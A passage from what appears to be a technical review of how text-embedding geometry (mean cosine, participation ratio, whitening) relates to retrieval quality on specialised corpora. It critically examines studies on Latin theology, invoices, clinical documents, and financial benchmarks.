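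*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that embeddings can have a perfect IsoScore only if they form no clusters, which conflicts with the objective of a linear classifier. A low score can therefore result from clusters that a user wants.

How far the local picture holds is in dispute. Rajaee and Pilehvar measured isotropy with an older score, based on a sum over all N vectors w_i:

F(u) = Σ exp(u · w_i) and isotropy = min F(u) / max F(u)

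where u runs over the eigenvectors of the uncentred matrix. A value of 1 means full isotropy. They computed it for the whole cloud of token vectors, and then again with each cluster's mean subtracted.

| Model | Whole cloud | One mean subtracted | 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | 0.000003 | 0.015 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |

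BERT and RoBERTa embeddings look far more isotropic when measured within small regions of the space, as Cai and colleagues would expect. GPT-2 embeddings don't, and Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that this result contradicts Cai and colleagues' paper, which relied on cosine similarity.

Rajaee and Pilehvar's score depends on the length of the vectors as well as their directions. A value of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ corresponds to a difference of about 400 between exponents, and GPT-2's vectors are long enough to produce that, since *IsoScore* reports a coordinate of 198 in their mean. Vectors measured from the centre of a small cluster are also shorter, which by itself moves the score towards 1, so some of the improvement for BERT and RoBERTa may not reflect a change in shape. Rajaee and Pilehvar's plot of GPT-2 still shows vectors strung out along a line, so the disagreement isn't only about scale. Computing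 the participation ratio inside each cluster would be a fairer test.

An encoder can have an average cosine near zero on mixed text and still place every text on one narrow subject in a single tight cluster. Published figures for general text therefore don't rule out collapse on a homogeneous corpus.

### The margin between matching and random pairs

A check on the ranking needs some known matches, such as questions with their correct passages. The standardised margin compares them with random pairs:

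margin = (m₊ − m₀) / s₀

where m₊ is the average cosine of matching pairs, and m₀ and s₀ are the average and standard deviation for random pairs. Compressing all the scores evenly into a narrower range leaves the margin unchanged.

De la Selle (2026), in *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, tested the margin on Augustine's *De Trinitate*, a work of Latin theology that constantly quotes and alludes to the Bible. Experts have identified the verses. For each of 1,189 sentences, De la Selle used eight encoders to search 37,227 verses for the right one.

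| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Margin | Right verse ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBerta, after contrastive training | 0.26 | 6.0 | 61% |
| multilingual-e5-base, after training on Latin parallels | 0.60 | 3.8 | 48% |
| SPhilBerta, after training on Latin parallels | 0.53 | 3.1 | 43% |
| LaBerta | 0.46 | 3.1 | 42% |
| LaBerta, after reconstruction training | 0.67 | 3.2 | 40% |
| SPhilBerta | 0.51 | 2.6 | 39% |
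| multilingual-e5-base | 0.83 | 2.6 | 37% |
| LaBSE | 0.60 | 1.7 | 30% |

The Spearman correlation with retrieval was 0.90 for the margin and −0.62 for the mean cosine. LaBSE and the further-trained E5 encoder show this difference most clearly. They have the same average cosine for random pairs and the same cosine for matching pairs, about 0.71, yet E5's success rate is 18 points higher. Their margins must therefore differ because the random sentence–verse pairs have a different average or spread in each encoder.

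De la Selle considers the correlations only descriptive because eight encoders are too few to support more. Several of the encoders are also versions of one another. The margin also had an unfair advantage, because it uses the same expert labels as the retrieval test, whereas mean cosine uses none. The result is therefore better evidence that mean cosine is a poor substitute for labels than that the margin is an especially good statistic.

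The margin doesn't account for the size of the collection or for near-identical texts. The right text has to outscore the best wrong one, and the best wrong one scores higher in a larger collection. If random scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 1,000 lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A margin of 4 could therefore be comfortable in a small archive but inadequate in a large one. The margin also compares matches only with random pairs, which are easier to tell apart from matches than near-identical clauses are, so an encoder can have a wide margin and still confuse such clauses.

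The check should also resemble the task the embeddings will be used for. Reconstruction training, in which the encoder learns to restore deleted words, raised LaBerta's mean cosine from 0.46 to 0.67 and slightly lowered its success at finding the exact verse. But it also made LaBerta the best of all the encoders at detecting whether a sentence contained any biblical reuse. A sentence with a reuse outscored one without in 90 percent of comparisons, up from 82 percent before the training.

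A study of telecom retrieval uses the overlap between the two score distributions, instead of the margin, in its experiments on reshaping the vectors.

### Rewordings against real differences

Some corpora have no queries or known matches. Users can then create matches by rewording a sample of texts without changing their meaning. For each text t, let t′ be its rewording and t* the most similar text in the corpus with a different meaning. The check is the ratio

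average of (1 − cos(t, t′)) / average of (1 − cos(t, t*))

together with the share of texts for which t′ is closer than t*. If rewording a clause moves its embedding by 0.03, and the nearest clause with a different meaning is 0.02 away, wording counts for more than meaning. This is a lost distinction, whatever the average cosine. The rewordings have to differ properly from the originals, since an encoder can recognise a text that keeps most of its words without registering what it means.

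Rajaee and Pilehvar ran a similar comparison on single words. They measured the distance between occurrences of the same verb, using verbs with several senses from about 37,000 annotated sentences. In BERT, two occurrences with the same tense and meaning were 13.4 apart on average. A different meaning raised that to 14.2, and a different tense to 14.9. RoBERTa showed the same order. In GPT-2, a different meaning slightly lowered the distance, from 48.8 to 48.2, while a different tense raised it to 50.9. In all three models, then, occurrences that shared a tense but not a meaning were closer on average than occurrences that shared a meaning but not a tense. These results are for raw token vectors, and sentence encoders trained for retrieval may do better, but the comparison detects a ranking error that measures of spread would miss.

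### A classifier for known groups

If people have already sorted some of the texts into groups, a linear classifier can test whether the embeddings contain the difference. Train it on part of the sample and compute its accuracy a on the rest. If b is the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, then

(a − b) / (1 − b)

is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. A second figure should accompany it: the accuracy of giving each text the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine. If the classifier does much better than the neighbours, the embeddings hold the distinction, but cosine doesn't use it well.

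Yılmaz and colleagues trained two small Turkish models with the same architecture, data and number of steps. They trained one only to fill in hidden words, and the other to predict the next word for the first quarter of its steps.

| Measure | Hidden words only | Next word first |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of linear classifiers | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| Right passage ranked first by cosine | 3.0% | 10.9% |
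| Mean cosine of random pairs | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Largest variance share | 28.1% | 11.9% |

Classifiers perform almost equally well with both models, but cosine search works more than three times as well with the second. Yılmaz and colleagues attribute this to the dominant direction, which affects cosine similarity but which a classifier can learn to ignore. This is plausible but not proved, because they trained each model only once and didn't test what happens when the direction is removed. On a similarity test that also relies on cosine, the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.48 to 0.50, a small gain if one direction was distorting the comparisons.

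A classifier can also mislead. If the embeddings have more coordinates than there are training texts, it can fit even random labels, so it should be tested on unseen texts and compared with a control run on shuffled labels. Near-copies of a text should all go on the same side of the split between training and test texts. Groups that are easy to separate show little. For example, both models scored 97.39 percent on a Turkish task that sorted news into five categories.

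### A protocol

No cut-off for any of these measures holds across encoders, so the corpus needs a comparison with general text.

1. Remove exact copies and near-copies from the corpus. Embed the rest with the same prompt, pooling and scaling as the system in use, and keep the results in 32-bit precision.
2. Collect a reference corpus of texts on many subjects in the same language, such as encyclopedia passages and news. Cut or select them so that their lengths match, because longer texts often have more similar embeddings. Use the same encoder and prompt.
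3. Draw the same number of texts from each corpus. Compute the average and standard deviation of the random-pair cosines, ‖μ‖, and the variance of μ · x.
4. Compute the largest variance share by coordinate and by principal direction, and the participation ratio. Then divide the corpus into a few clusters and repeat the calculation within each.
5. Estimate the intrinsic dimension if the prompt is in question. It can be left out otherwise.
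6. Run at least one check with known answers: the margin and the rank of the right text if matches exist, rewordings if they don't, and a classifier if there are labelled groups.
7. Read the failures. A person who can't tell two texts apart either has found a limit of the text, not of the encoder.

About 1,000 texts per corpus are enough for the average cosine and for a rough intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio needs more, because a small sample makes a cloud look flatter than it is. For normally distributed data, approximately,

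1 / measured ratio = 1 / true ratio + 1 / n

An encoder that really uses 200 directions would appear to use 133 with 400 texts, 182 with 2,000 and 196 with 10,000. The formula still gives only 167 with 1,024 texts, which suggests that Tsukagoshi and Sasano are somewhat optimistic in regarding IsoScore as stable once there are more texts than coordinates. A few thousand texts are a reasonable minimum. For smaller corpora, Rudman and Eickhoff propose a variant of IsoScore with a steadier estimate of the covariance. Using an equally small reference sample also helps, because the bias then affects both samples similarly.

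The checks with known answers usually have the smallest samples. In de la Selle's Latin test, which had 1,189 queries, the best encoder's estimated success rate was between 58 and 63 percent. A companion test in Greek had 106 queries, so the uncertainty is about nine points either way. A few dozen queries can therefore expose a failure, but distinguishing two decent encoders takes several hundred.

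The next table gives a diagnosis for each of the most common combinations of results. Except in the first row, "high" and "concentrated" are relative to the reference corpus.

| Average cosine | Variance around the mean | Checks with known answers | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on both corpora | Even | Good | Narrow score range caused by the encoder. Reset any thresholds. |
| High on this corpus only | Even | Good | Crowding caused by the shared subject. Reset thresholds and avoid 16-bit scores. |
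| High, with large differences in μ · x | Even | The same few documents keep appearing in results | Hubs. Test centring. |
| Any | Concentrated, also within clusters | Cosine poor, classifier good | A dominant direction distorts cosine. Test removing it. |
| Any | Concentrated overall, even within clusters | Good within and between groups | Ordinary clusters. No repair needed. |
| Any | Any | Rewordings farther away than different texts, classifier near chance | Lost distinction, provided that people can see it in the text. |

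When the geometry and the checks with known answers conflict, the checks should take precedence. An encoder that passes them needs no repair, even with an average cosine of 0.95. If an encoder fails them although its vectors are spread almost evenly, it still has a problem, which centring or whitening is unlikely to solve. The classifier's failure is the least conclusive result in the table, because too few labelled texts or a difference that no linear rule captures would also cause it.

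## Measurements of encoders on specialised corpora

Four studies from 2026 measured encoders on transport papers, invoices and clinical documents, but none included a control run on general text. Without one, crowding caused by the corpus can't be distinguished from crowding caused by the encoder. The studies are therefore much better evidence about encoders than about the effect of a narrow subject.

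### Transport papers

Choi embedded the titles and abstracts of the transport papers with SPECTER2 and compared about 200,000 random pairs. The median cosine was 0.833. Choi then subtracted the mean vector, removed the direction with the most remaining variance, and rescaled every coordinate to the same variance. The median dropped to −0.010.

Centring had evidently removed the corpus mean before the top direction was taken out. That direction held 9.6 percent of the variance, but it would have held roughly 83 percent if it still contained the mean. This counts against Choi's claim that removing the direction was the decisive step because it encodes the mean. Centring alone brings the average cosine close to zero in any corpus, so the drop from 0.833 to −0.010 is no evidence that the corrected vectors represent the papers better.

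Choi tested the vectors by predicting future coauthors, so the test compared authors instead of papers. Each author's vector was a weighted average over that author's papers up to 2019, combining corrected SPECTER2 embeddings with information about subject keywords and journals. For each author, Choi listed up to 20 of the most similar people who were at least three links away in the coauthor network. Of the 433,988 predicted pairs, 638 (0.147 percent) wrote a paper together between 2020 and 2025, about 33 times the rate for random pairs.

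Uncorrected SPECTER2 did slightly better on this test than the corrected combination. Choi puts its advantage at one to two percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a precision of 0.147 percent, so the size of the difference is unclear. Choi attributes the advantage to the closest few neighbours keeping their order even when almost every pair looks similar. This result is evidence against Choi's claim elsewhere that the uncorrected median of 0.833 is fatal for any method based on nearest neighbours.

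Choi kept the correction for other reasons. One was that a map of authors would supposedly collapse into a single blob without it. The correction is most clearly justified where the analysis uses absolute scores. For example, one step ignores links with a cosine below 0.60, which would exclude almost nothing if the typical score were 0.83.

It is unknown how much of the 0.833 median is due to the papers all being about transport. The corpus is fairly broad, with papers on asphalt, batteries, airline competition and the psychology of drivers. SPECTER2 might give a similar median for papers drawn from all of science.

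### Invoices

Ceccherini and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of shared text by embedding each invoice in three versions. The first contained only the vendor, date and price. The second added the line items, which describe the goods or services, and the third also labelled every field (e.g. "Vendor Name", "Invoice Date"). The table gives the average cosine between pairs of invoices and the F1 score for fuel invoices from a classifier trained on the same vectors.

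| Text of the invoice | MiniLM: cosine | MiniLM: fuel F1 | DeBERTa, mean pooling: cosine | DeBERTa, mean pooling: fuel F1 | DeBERTa, first token: cosine | DeBERTa, first token: fuel F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, date, price | 0.365 | 0.60 | 0.973 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| With line items | 0.282 | 0.87 | 0.933 | 0.70 | 0.992 | 0.62 |
| With line items and labels | 0.496 | 0.82 | 0.949 | 0.73 | 0.993 | 0.51 |

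The labels add the same seven words to every invoice. With MiniLM, this raised the average cosine from 0.28 to 0.50, although the purchases were the same, and lowered the fuel score only from 0.87 to 0.82. Leaving out the line items gave a lower average cosine than adding the labels, 0.365, but reduced the fuel score to 0.60. The scores for most other categories follow the same order. For these classifiers, the information in the text mattered more than how closely the vectors were packed.

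When line items were included, DeBERTa's first-token vectors lay in a very narrow cone. Their average cosine similarity was 0.992, and a single direction, which mostly reflected the length of the vectors, held at least 80 percent of the variance. A classifier using these vectors still reached an F1 of 0.88 on accountancy fees, against 0.51 for the less crowded mean-pooled vectors. The comparison isn't exact, because the first-token classifier used DeBERTa's standard classification head. On most other categories, the two scores were closer or mean pooling did better.

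Crowded vectors can also be a reasonable starting point for further training. Ceccherini and colleagues trained the last two layers of each encoder together with the classifier and added a short description of the client's business to each invoice. Accuracy reached 96.1 percent with MiniLM and 95.0 percent with mean-pooled DeBERTa. The F1 score for Directors' Loan Account rose from 0.12 with fixed MiniLM vectors to 0.71. Part of this gain probably comes from the added description, since the best version without it scored 0.53.

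DeBERTa was less robust, however, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent when the researchers trained six layers, probably because it has too many parameters for so few invoices. For a client whose invoices were absent from the training data, MiniLM needed about 100 labelled examples to reach an F1 of 0.9, and DeBERTa needed about 174. Ceccherini and colleagues link MiniLM's advantage to its more even geometry, but they compared only two families of encoder. The two also differ in size and training, so geometry is only one possible explanation.

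Ceccherini and colleagues also conclude that the invoice vectors form locally isotropic clusters, because the average cosine within a category fell to almost zero once they had subtracted the category's mean. Centring has this effect on practically any group, so the result is weak evidence about the shape of the clusters. Their comparison of the clusters with known groups is more informative. It shows that MiniLM, without further training, groups invoices mainly by vendor. The normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.8 between its clusters and the vendors, and 0.5 to 0.6 between its clusters and the accounting categories.

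Figures from another study provide a rough substitute for the missing control. Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.018 for the same MiniLM encoder on general-language datasets, far below the 0.28 to 0.50 on invoices. This suggests that the corpus has a large effect on the average cosine. But invoices also share a format and differ from ordinary sentences in length, so the gap can't be attributed to their subject alone.

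### Thirteen configurations on clinical documents

Mikkelsen's *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* (July 2026) is the most detailed comparison of encoders on specialised text. Mikkelsen tested 11 models in 13 configurations on three clinical corpora of 100 documents each: dictated medical transcriptions, published case reports, and synthetic notes written by a language model. For each document, GPT-4o wrote one keyword query and one natural-language query from information about the document, such as its specialty. Only the document a query was written for counted as a correct result.

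The outcome measure was MRR@10, averaged over the three corpora and both kinds of query. Random guessing among 100 documents would score about 0.03. The table also shows the change in score after whitening.

| Configuration | Retrieval training | Main subject of training | Mean cosine | MRR@10 | Change after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | no | general | 0.974 | 0.523 | +0.160 |
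| BioBERT | no | biomedical | 0.958 | 0.396 | +0.196 |
| ClinicalBERT | no | clinical | 0.930 | 0.229 | +0.207 |
| BERT-base | no | general | 0.926 | 0.250 | +0.200 |
| BioMistral | no | biomedical | 0.65–0.92 | 0.424 | +0.161 |
| GTE-base | yes | general | 0.65–0.92 | 0.879 | −0.050 |
| BGE-base | yes | general | 0.65–0.92 | 0.872 | −0.046 |
| Nomic | yes | general | 0.65–0.92 | 0.862 | −0.051 |
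| MedCPT | yes | biomedical | 0.65–0.92 | 0.816 | −0.045 |
| E5-Mistral, mean pooling, no instruction | yes | general | 0.751 | 0.663 | +0.066 |
| Nomic, no prefixes | yes | general | 0.638 | 0.867 | −0.049 |
| E5-Mistral, as recommended | yes | general | 0.546 | 0.318 | +0.304 |
| BioLORD | yes | biomedical | 0.300 | 0.798 | −0.021 |

Mikkelsen divides the configurations into three tiers by mean cosine: extreme crowding (above 0.92), moderate (0.65 to 0.92) and reduced (below 0.65). All four in the extreme tier are raw language models, two of which had further training on biomedical or clinical text. BGE, GTE and Nomic, which are general encoders trained for retrieval, were less crowded and retrieved far better.

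Mean cosine predicts retrieval quality poorly within these broad groups. Phi-3-mini has the highest mean cosine of all but scores twice as high as BERT-base. BioLORD has by far the lowest, probably because its training explicitly rewards an even spread, yet GTE, BGE, Nomic and MedCPT all retrieve better. E5-Mistral with its recommended settings has the second-lowest but scores below BioBERT.

An earlier benchmark, Mikkelsen's *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2026), shows the same pattern with 500 documents per corpus. It appeared in May and took its keyword queries directly from the documents. On the transcriptions, the results for whole documents were:

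| Encoder | Mean cosine | Effective rank | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.974 | 286 | 0.175 |
| BioBERT | 0.950 | 257 | 0.165 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.905 | 222 | 0.129 |
| BGE-base | 0.671 | 314 | 0.759 |
| Nomic | 0.652 | 302 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.462 | 319 | 0.711 |
| BioLORD | 0.248 | 267 | 0.581 |

The raw models produce crowded embeddings and retrieve badly, but crowding alone doesn't explain the results, because among the retrieval-trained encoders, the two most crowded retrieve best. Effective rank doesn't explain them either. Phi-3-mini's embeddings use more directions than BioLORD's, but its retrieval score is less than a third as high.

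In the May benchmark, BioLORD scored 0.225 on the case reports with keyword queries and 0.884 when the queries were the documents' opening sentences. Copied sentences are easy queries, but the document vectors, and therefore their crowding, were the same in both tests. Average cosine between documents therefore can't predict retrieval without information about the queries.

BM25, a standard word-matching method that gives more weight to rare words, scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the three corpora of the July study, while no encoder averaged more than 0.88. The queries therefore contained enough information to identify most of the documents, and even the best encoders did not capture all of it.

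### Where the vectors spread out

Mikkelsen also measured retrieval after every layer of each model. In BGE-base, the score was 0.400 after the first layer, dropped to 0.106 after the fourth, and ended at 0.872. Most of the recovery came in the last one or two layers, where the vectors also spread over many more directions. The average cosine fell by 0.236 between the first and last layers. BERT-base, which has the same architecture but no retrieval training, scored 0.240 after the second layer, fell to 0.094, and recovered only to 0.250.

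This is consistent with contrastive training, since the loss compares the final vectors. Training could have produced both the wider spread and the better retrieval, so the spread may not have caused the improvement. In Phi-3-mini, the average cosine rose by 0.236 between the input and the last layer, but the retrieval score fell only slightly, from 0.551 to 0.522.

The scores after individual layers contradict Mikkelsen's description of the four configurations based on larger language models as improving steadily with depth. On this retrieval test, all four dropped almost to chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.05, about a third of the way through the layers. Three of them ended slightly below their score at the input layer.

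Across the 13 configurations, the participation ratio had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with retrieval. In nine of the 11 configurations with reported correlations, it also tracked the changes from layer to layer better than average cosine did. With only 100 documents, though, it can hardly distinguish between encoders that use many directions. The 0.74 correlation partly reflects the difference between encoders with and without retrieval training.

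### Training subject against training objective

If crowding came mainly from a lack of specialised training text, BioBERT and ClinicalBERT should have spread clinical documents better than general encoders did. To find out why they didn't, Mikkelsen compared pairs of related models:

- BERT-base and BGE-base share an architecture and learned from general text. BGE also had retrieval training, and scored 0.872 against 0.250.
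- BioMistral and E5-Mistral both descend from the language model Mistral-7B. With mean pooling for both, E5-Mistral scored 0.663 and BioMistral 0.424.
- BioLORD and BioBERT both learned from biomedical text. BioLORD, which had contrastive training, scored 0.798 against 0.398 for BioBERT.

Only the comparison of BERT-base with BGE-base isolates the effect of the training objective reasonably well. E5-Mistral and BioMistral differ in subject as well as objective, and BioLORD has a different architecture from BioBERT. The objective differs within all three pairs, so none of the comparisons directly measures the effect of subject.

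Four of Mikkelsen's configurations can be arranged so that both factors vary. All of them have the BERT-base architecture.

| | General text | Biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval training | BERT-base: cosine 0.926, MRR 0.250 | BioBERT: cosine 0.958, MRR 0.396 |
| Retrieval training | BGE-base: cosine 0.65–0.92, MRR 0.872 | MedCPT: cosine 0.65–0.92, MRR 0.816 |

Retrieval training is associated with a gain of 0.62 for the general encoders and 0.42 for the biomedical ones. The differences between general and biomedical encoders are much smaller and vary in direction. BioBERT beats BERT-base by 0.15, although its vectors are slightly more crowded, while MedCPT trails BGE-base by 0.06. Training on biomedical text thus seems to have improved BioBERT's retrieval without spreading out its vectors.

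The four encoders also differ in the size and quality of their training sets, and MedCPT uses first-token pooling and has separate encoders for queries and documents. These differences could easily account for 0.06 but are less likely to account for 0.62.

An encoder's subject can still matter when the corpus closely resembles its training data. MedCPT was trained on pairs of search queries and articles from PubMed, a database of medical research. In the May benchmark, with keyword queries, it was the best encoder on published case reports, scoring 0.569 against 0.460 for Nomic and 0.459 for BGE. On dictated transcriptions it scored 0.624, well behind BGE at 0.759. When the queries were the documents' opening sentences, it no longer led on the case reports. Knowing that an encoder is biomedical is therefore not enough to predict whether it suits a particular corpus.

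### The whitening trial

Mikkelsen then tested whether crowding can be corrected without retraining. The method, ZCA whitening, subtracts the mean μ of the documents from each vector x and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

x′ = W(x − μ), where W = U(Λ + εI)^(−1/2)Uᵀ

U contains the principal directions of the documents, and Λ contains their variances. The matrix W shrinks directions with a large variance and magnifies those with a small one. The constant ε prevents division by zero. Every vector is then rescaled to length 1. Mikkelsen computed μ and W from the documents only, then applied them to the queries.

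Mikkelsen tested the transform on new documents by fitting it on 80 of the 100 documents in each corpus, then running the queries for the other 20 against all 100. Seven configurations gained between 0.066 and 0.304, and six lost between 0.021 and 0.051. BioLORD's loss was about the size of its standard error, so it may be due to chance. Most of the other losses were two to three times their standard errors.

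Whitening closed only part of the gap between raw and retrieval-trained encoders. BERT-base rose from 0.250 to 0.449, about a third of the way to BGE-base. Phi-3-mini, the best of the raw models, reached 0.683, while MedCPT still scored 0.770 even though whitening lowered its score. If crowding were the only problem with the raw vectors, a successful correction should have closed more of the gap.

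### How far to trust the gains

Eighty documents are far too few for this transform. The vectors have between 768 and 4,096 coordinates, but 80 centred documents span only 79 directions. In all the others, the measured variance is zero, so the multiplier is 1/√ε, or 316 with Mikkelsen's default ε of 0.00001. For BERT-base, the average variance in the 79 measured directions is about 0.0009, which gives a multiplier of about 32. The transform therefore magnifies the directions with no data roughly ten times as strongly as a typical measured direction.

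This could make the test easier than it looks. The queries and the 20 new documents have components in the unmeasured directions, but the 80 fitted documents don't. If those directions dominate the whitened query, it can closely match only a new document. The right answer is always a new document, so most of the 80 fitted ones would have little chance of ranking first. Mikkelsen found broadly the same pattern after fitting the transform on all 100 documents, which removes this advantage, so the advantage can't explain the whole result.

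A small sample also makes the change in geometry meaningless. When there are fewer documents than coordinates and ε is small enough, whitening places all the fitted documents the same distance apart, whatever they are about, so their average cosine after whitening is always low.

The results depend heavily on ε. Mikkelsen varied it from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻², and for some encoders whitening's effect on MRR varied by as much as 0.75. Several encoders gained at some settings and lost at others. BGE, GTE, Nomic, MedCPT and BioLORD lost at every setting, so the reversals must have occurred among the encoders that whitening is supposed to help. Their largest gains mostly came at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻², the multipliers become almost equal for a crowded model such as BERT-base, and whitening does little more than centre the embeddings.

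Mikkelsen expects the problem to disappear with the tens of thousands of documents that hospitals hold, because the variances could then be measured properly. More documents would plausibly remove the instability, but the gains might not remain. Whitening was also less effective on the synthetic notes, whose vocabulary is 58 percent smaller than that of the natural texts. This suggests that whitening may help less on homogeneous corpora, where a correction would be most useful.

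Another problem for the interpretation is that the group that gained, which Mikkelsen labels "non–retrieval-trained", includes both configurations of E5-Mistral, a model trained for retrieval. These configurations had the smallest and largest reported gains, 0.066 and 0.304. The five models without retrieval training gained between 0.160 and 0.207.

Mikkelsen acknowledges the exception and explains that the groups are defined by how the encoders respond to whitening, which makes it true by definition that one group gains and the other loses. Mikkelsen adds that E5-Mistral's geometry is "uncalibrated", but its mean cosine of 0.546 is lower than that of most encoders that whitening hurt. The data show only that whitening helped all five raw models at the default setting, slightly hurt most of the retrieval-trained encoders, and helped one retrieval-trained model that was performing unusually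 badly.

It is unclear why E5-Mistral did so badly. Its score more than doubled, from 0.318 to 0.663, when Mikkelsen switched from last-token to mean pooling and removed the instruction from the input. Mikkelsen made both changes at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Mikkelsen suggests that clinical text doesn't suit the recommended last-token pooling. A set-up error, such as reading the vector of a padding token instead of the last real one, could also have lowered the score. A run on general text would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because such an error would lower the scores there too.

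The ranking of encoders is better supported than the whitening result. Mikkelsen repeated the comparison on 500 other case reports and 400 other transcriptions. The rankings of the eight smaller configurations from the original benchmark correlated with the first results at 0.95 and 0.93. Much of this agreement comes from the wide gap between raw and retrieval-trained encoders, so it doesn't confirm the order within each group. The other five configurations also kept their order, but their average scores fell by 0.10 to 0.25 as the number of candidates grew. A hospital archive would be a much harder test because it may hold a million documents, many of them near-copies.

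### Does general training cause the crowding?

The clinical results contradict the simple form of the argument usually made by people who blame general training, that an encoder packs specialised texts together because it has seen too little of the specialty. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT had been trained on far more medical text than BGE or GTE, yet their vectors were more crowded and their retrieval was much worse. Training on a subject is therefore not enough to make a model separate texts on that subject by angle. The training objective seems to matter more, and the best evidence for this is the comparison of BERT-base with BGE-base.

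Contrastive training on pairs of matching clinical texts might still teach a general retrieval-trained encoder distinctions that it now misses, since it may have been trained on few such pairs. BioLORD and MedCPT had biomedical training of roughly this kind. BioLORD's embeddings were much less crowded than those of the general encoders and MedCPT's were not clearly less crowded, while both models retrieved slightly worse in the July study. But both differ from BGE and GTE in more than the subject of their training pairs, so these results don't show whether training a general encoder on clinical pairs would help.

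The clinical studies also can't show whether general encoders crowd medical documents more than other documents. BERT-base's average cosine was 0.926 on the clinical documents and 0.549 in Parupudi's measurements on general-language datasets. This again suggests an effect of the corpus, but the clinical documents typically run to several hundred words, and their length and mixed content could account for much of the difference.

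Finding one patient's record among 100 is a fairly coarse task. The patients have different diseases, ages and histories, so an encoder can succeed without distinguishing a note that confirms a diagnosis from one that rules it out. The high scores of BGE and GTE show that a general encoder can search clinical text well despite moderately crowded vectors, but not whether it can separate two documents that differ only in such a detail.

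## Tests of whether fine distinctions survive

Some tests are much harder than finding one patient's record among 100. They use collections full of overlapping passages, or pairs of sentences that differ only in a number, and they count ranking errors instead of measuring how close together the scores are.

### Financial text against general text

MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark) is the standard general test of encoders and covers tasks such as retrieval, classification and clustering. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?*, built a financial counterpart, FinMTEB, from 64 datasets in English and Chinese, including annual reports, news and earnings calls. They compared seven general encoders on the two benchmarks.

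| Encoder | MTEB | FinMTEB | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-en-icl | 71.67 | 63.09 | 8.58 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 67.16 | 59.98 | 7.18 |
| E5-mistral | 66.63 | 64.75 | 1.88 |
| bge-large | 64.23 | 58.95 | 5.28 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 62.26 | 61.36 | 0.90 |
| instructor-base | 59.54 | 54.79 | 4.75 |
| all-MiniLM-L12 | 56.53 | 54.31 | 2.22 |

All seven general encoders scored lower on financial text, by 4.4 points on average. Their drops ranged from 0.9 to 8.6 points even though none was specialised for finance, so unfamiliar language is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The encoder with the best general score, bge-en-icl, had the largest drop, perhaps because its training data resembled the MTEB datasets unusually closely.

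The encoders scored lower on the financial datasets than on MTEB datasets of similar difficulty. Tang and Yang made this comparison because the financial datasets may be harder overall, with sentences averaging 26 tokens, against 18 in MTEB. They estimated the difficulty of each dataset in four ways: the error rate of the language model GPT-4o mini on questions made from it, the unpredictability of its words, a readability formula, and the distance between grammatically linked words.

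Tang and Yang's regression analysis adds less than it seems to. For each benchmark, they fitted a line that predicts scores from difficulty, then compared the two lines at zero difficulty. When difficulty is measured by the distance between linked words, the lines start at 1.23 for general text and 0.94 for financial text. Tang and Yang say they rescaled scores and difficulty to run from 0 to 1, but a predicted score of 1.23 suggests that the regression used the raw distances. No ordinary text has a distance near zero. At 2.85, the average for the financial texts, the lines predict 0.46 and 0.42. On this measure, difficulty explains much of the gap, though not all of it.

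An encoder's rank on general benchmarks seems to loosely predict its rank on financial ones. The average scores of the seven encoders in Tang and Yang's table have a Spearman correlation of 0.75 between the two. Tang and Yang conclude that general rank doesn't predict financial rank, because none of their correlations for individual tasks is statistically significant. These range from −0.80 for classification to 0.60 for summarisation. But the reported p-values match a sample of five encoders rather than seven, and with five encoders even a correlation of 0.80 isn't significant.

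The published FinMTEB scores only cover encoders up to early 2025. They leave out Google's Gemini Embedding and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, which *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) lists among the best on MTEB. Several of the tests described below include Qwen3-Embedding.

### Where word counts beat encoders

*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) extended the comparison to 14 encoders and a baseline that represents each text only by how often each word occurs in it. The table gives Spearman correlations with human judgements for the similarity task and NDCG@10 for retrieval.

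| Method | Similarity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.485 | 0.208 |
| BERT | 0.379 | 0.021 |
| bge-large | 0.340 | 0.646 |
| E5-mistral | 0.380 | 0.675 |
| Echo | 0.438 | 0.644 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.362 | 0.711 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.415 | 0.746 |

Word counts scored higher than all 14 encoders on the similarity task, although most of the encoders were far better at retrieval. Tang and Yang attribute this partly to boilerplate in annual reports, which gives passages similar embeddings even when the few informative words differ. The similarity task has only two English datasets, both from annual reports, so the result may not extend to other financial text.

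Crowding alone doesn't explain the low similarity scores. Raw BERT vectors are usually more crowded than bge-large vectors, but BERT did slightly better on this task. Retrieval training evidently helps an encoder much more with matching a question to a relevant passage than with judging small changes in a standard paragraph.

### RARE: retrieval where passages overlap

Specialised collections often repeat the same facts in many documents. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured this overlap in four collections of 3,200 to 4,100 passages each: annual reports filed with the US financial regulator, US patents, the US Code of federal law, and Wikipedia articles as a general comparison.

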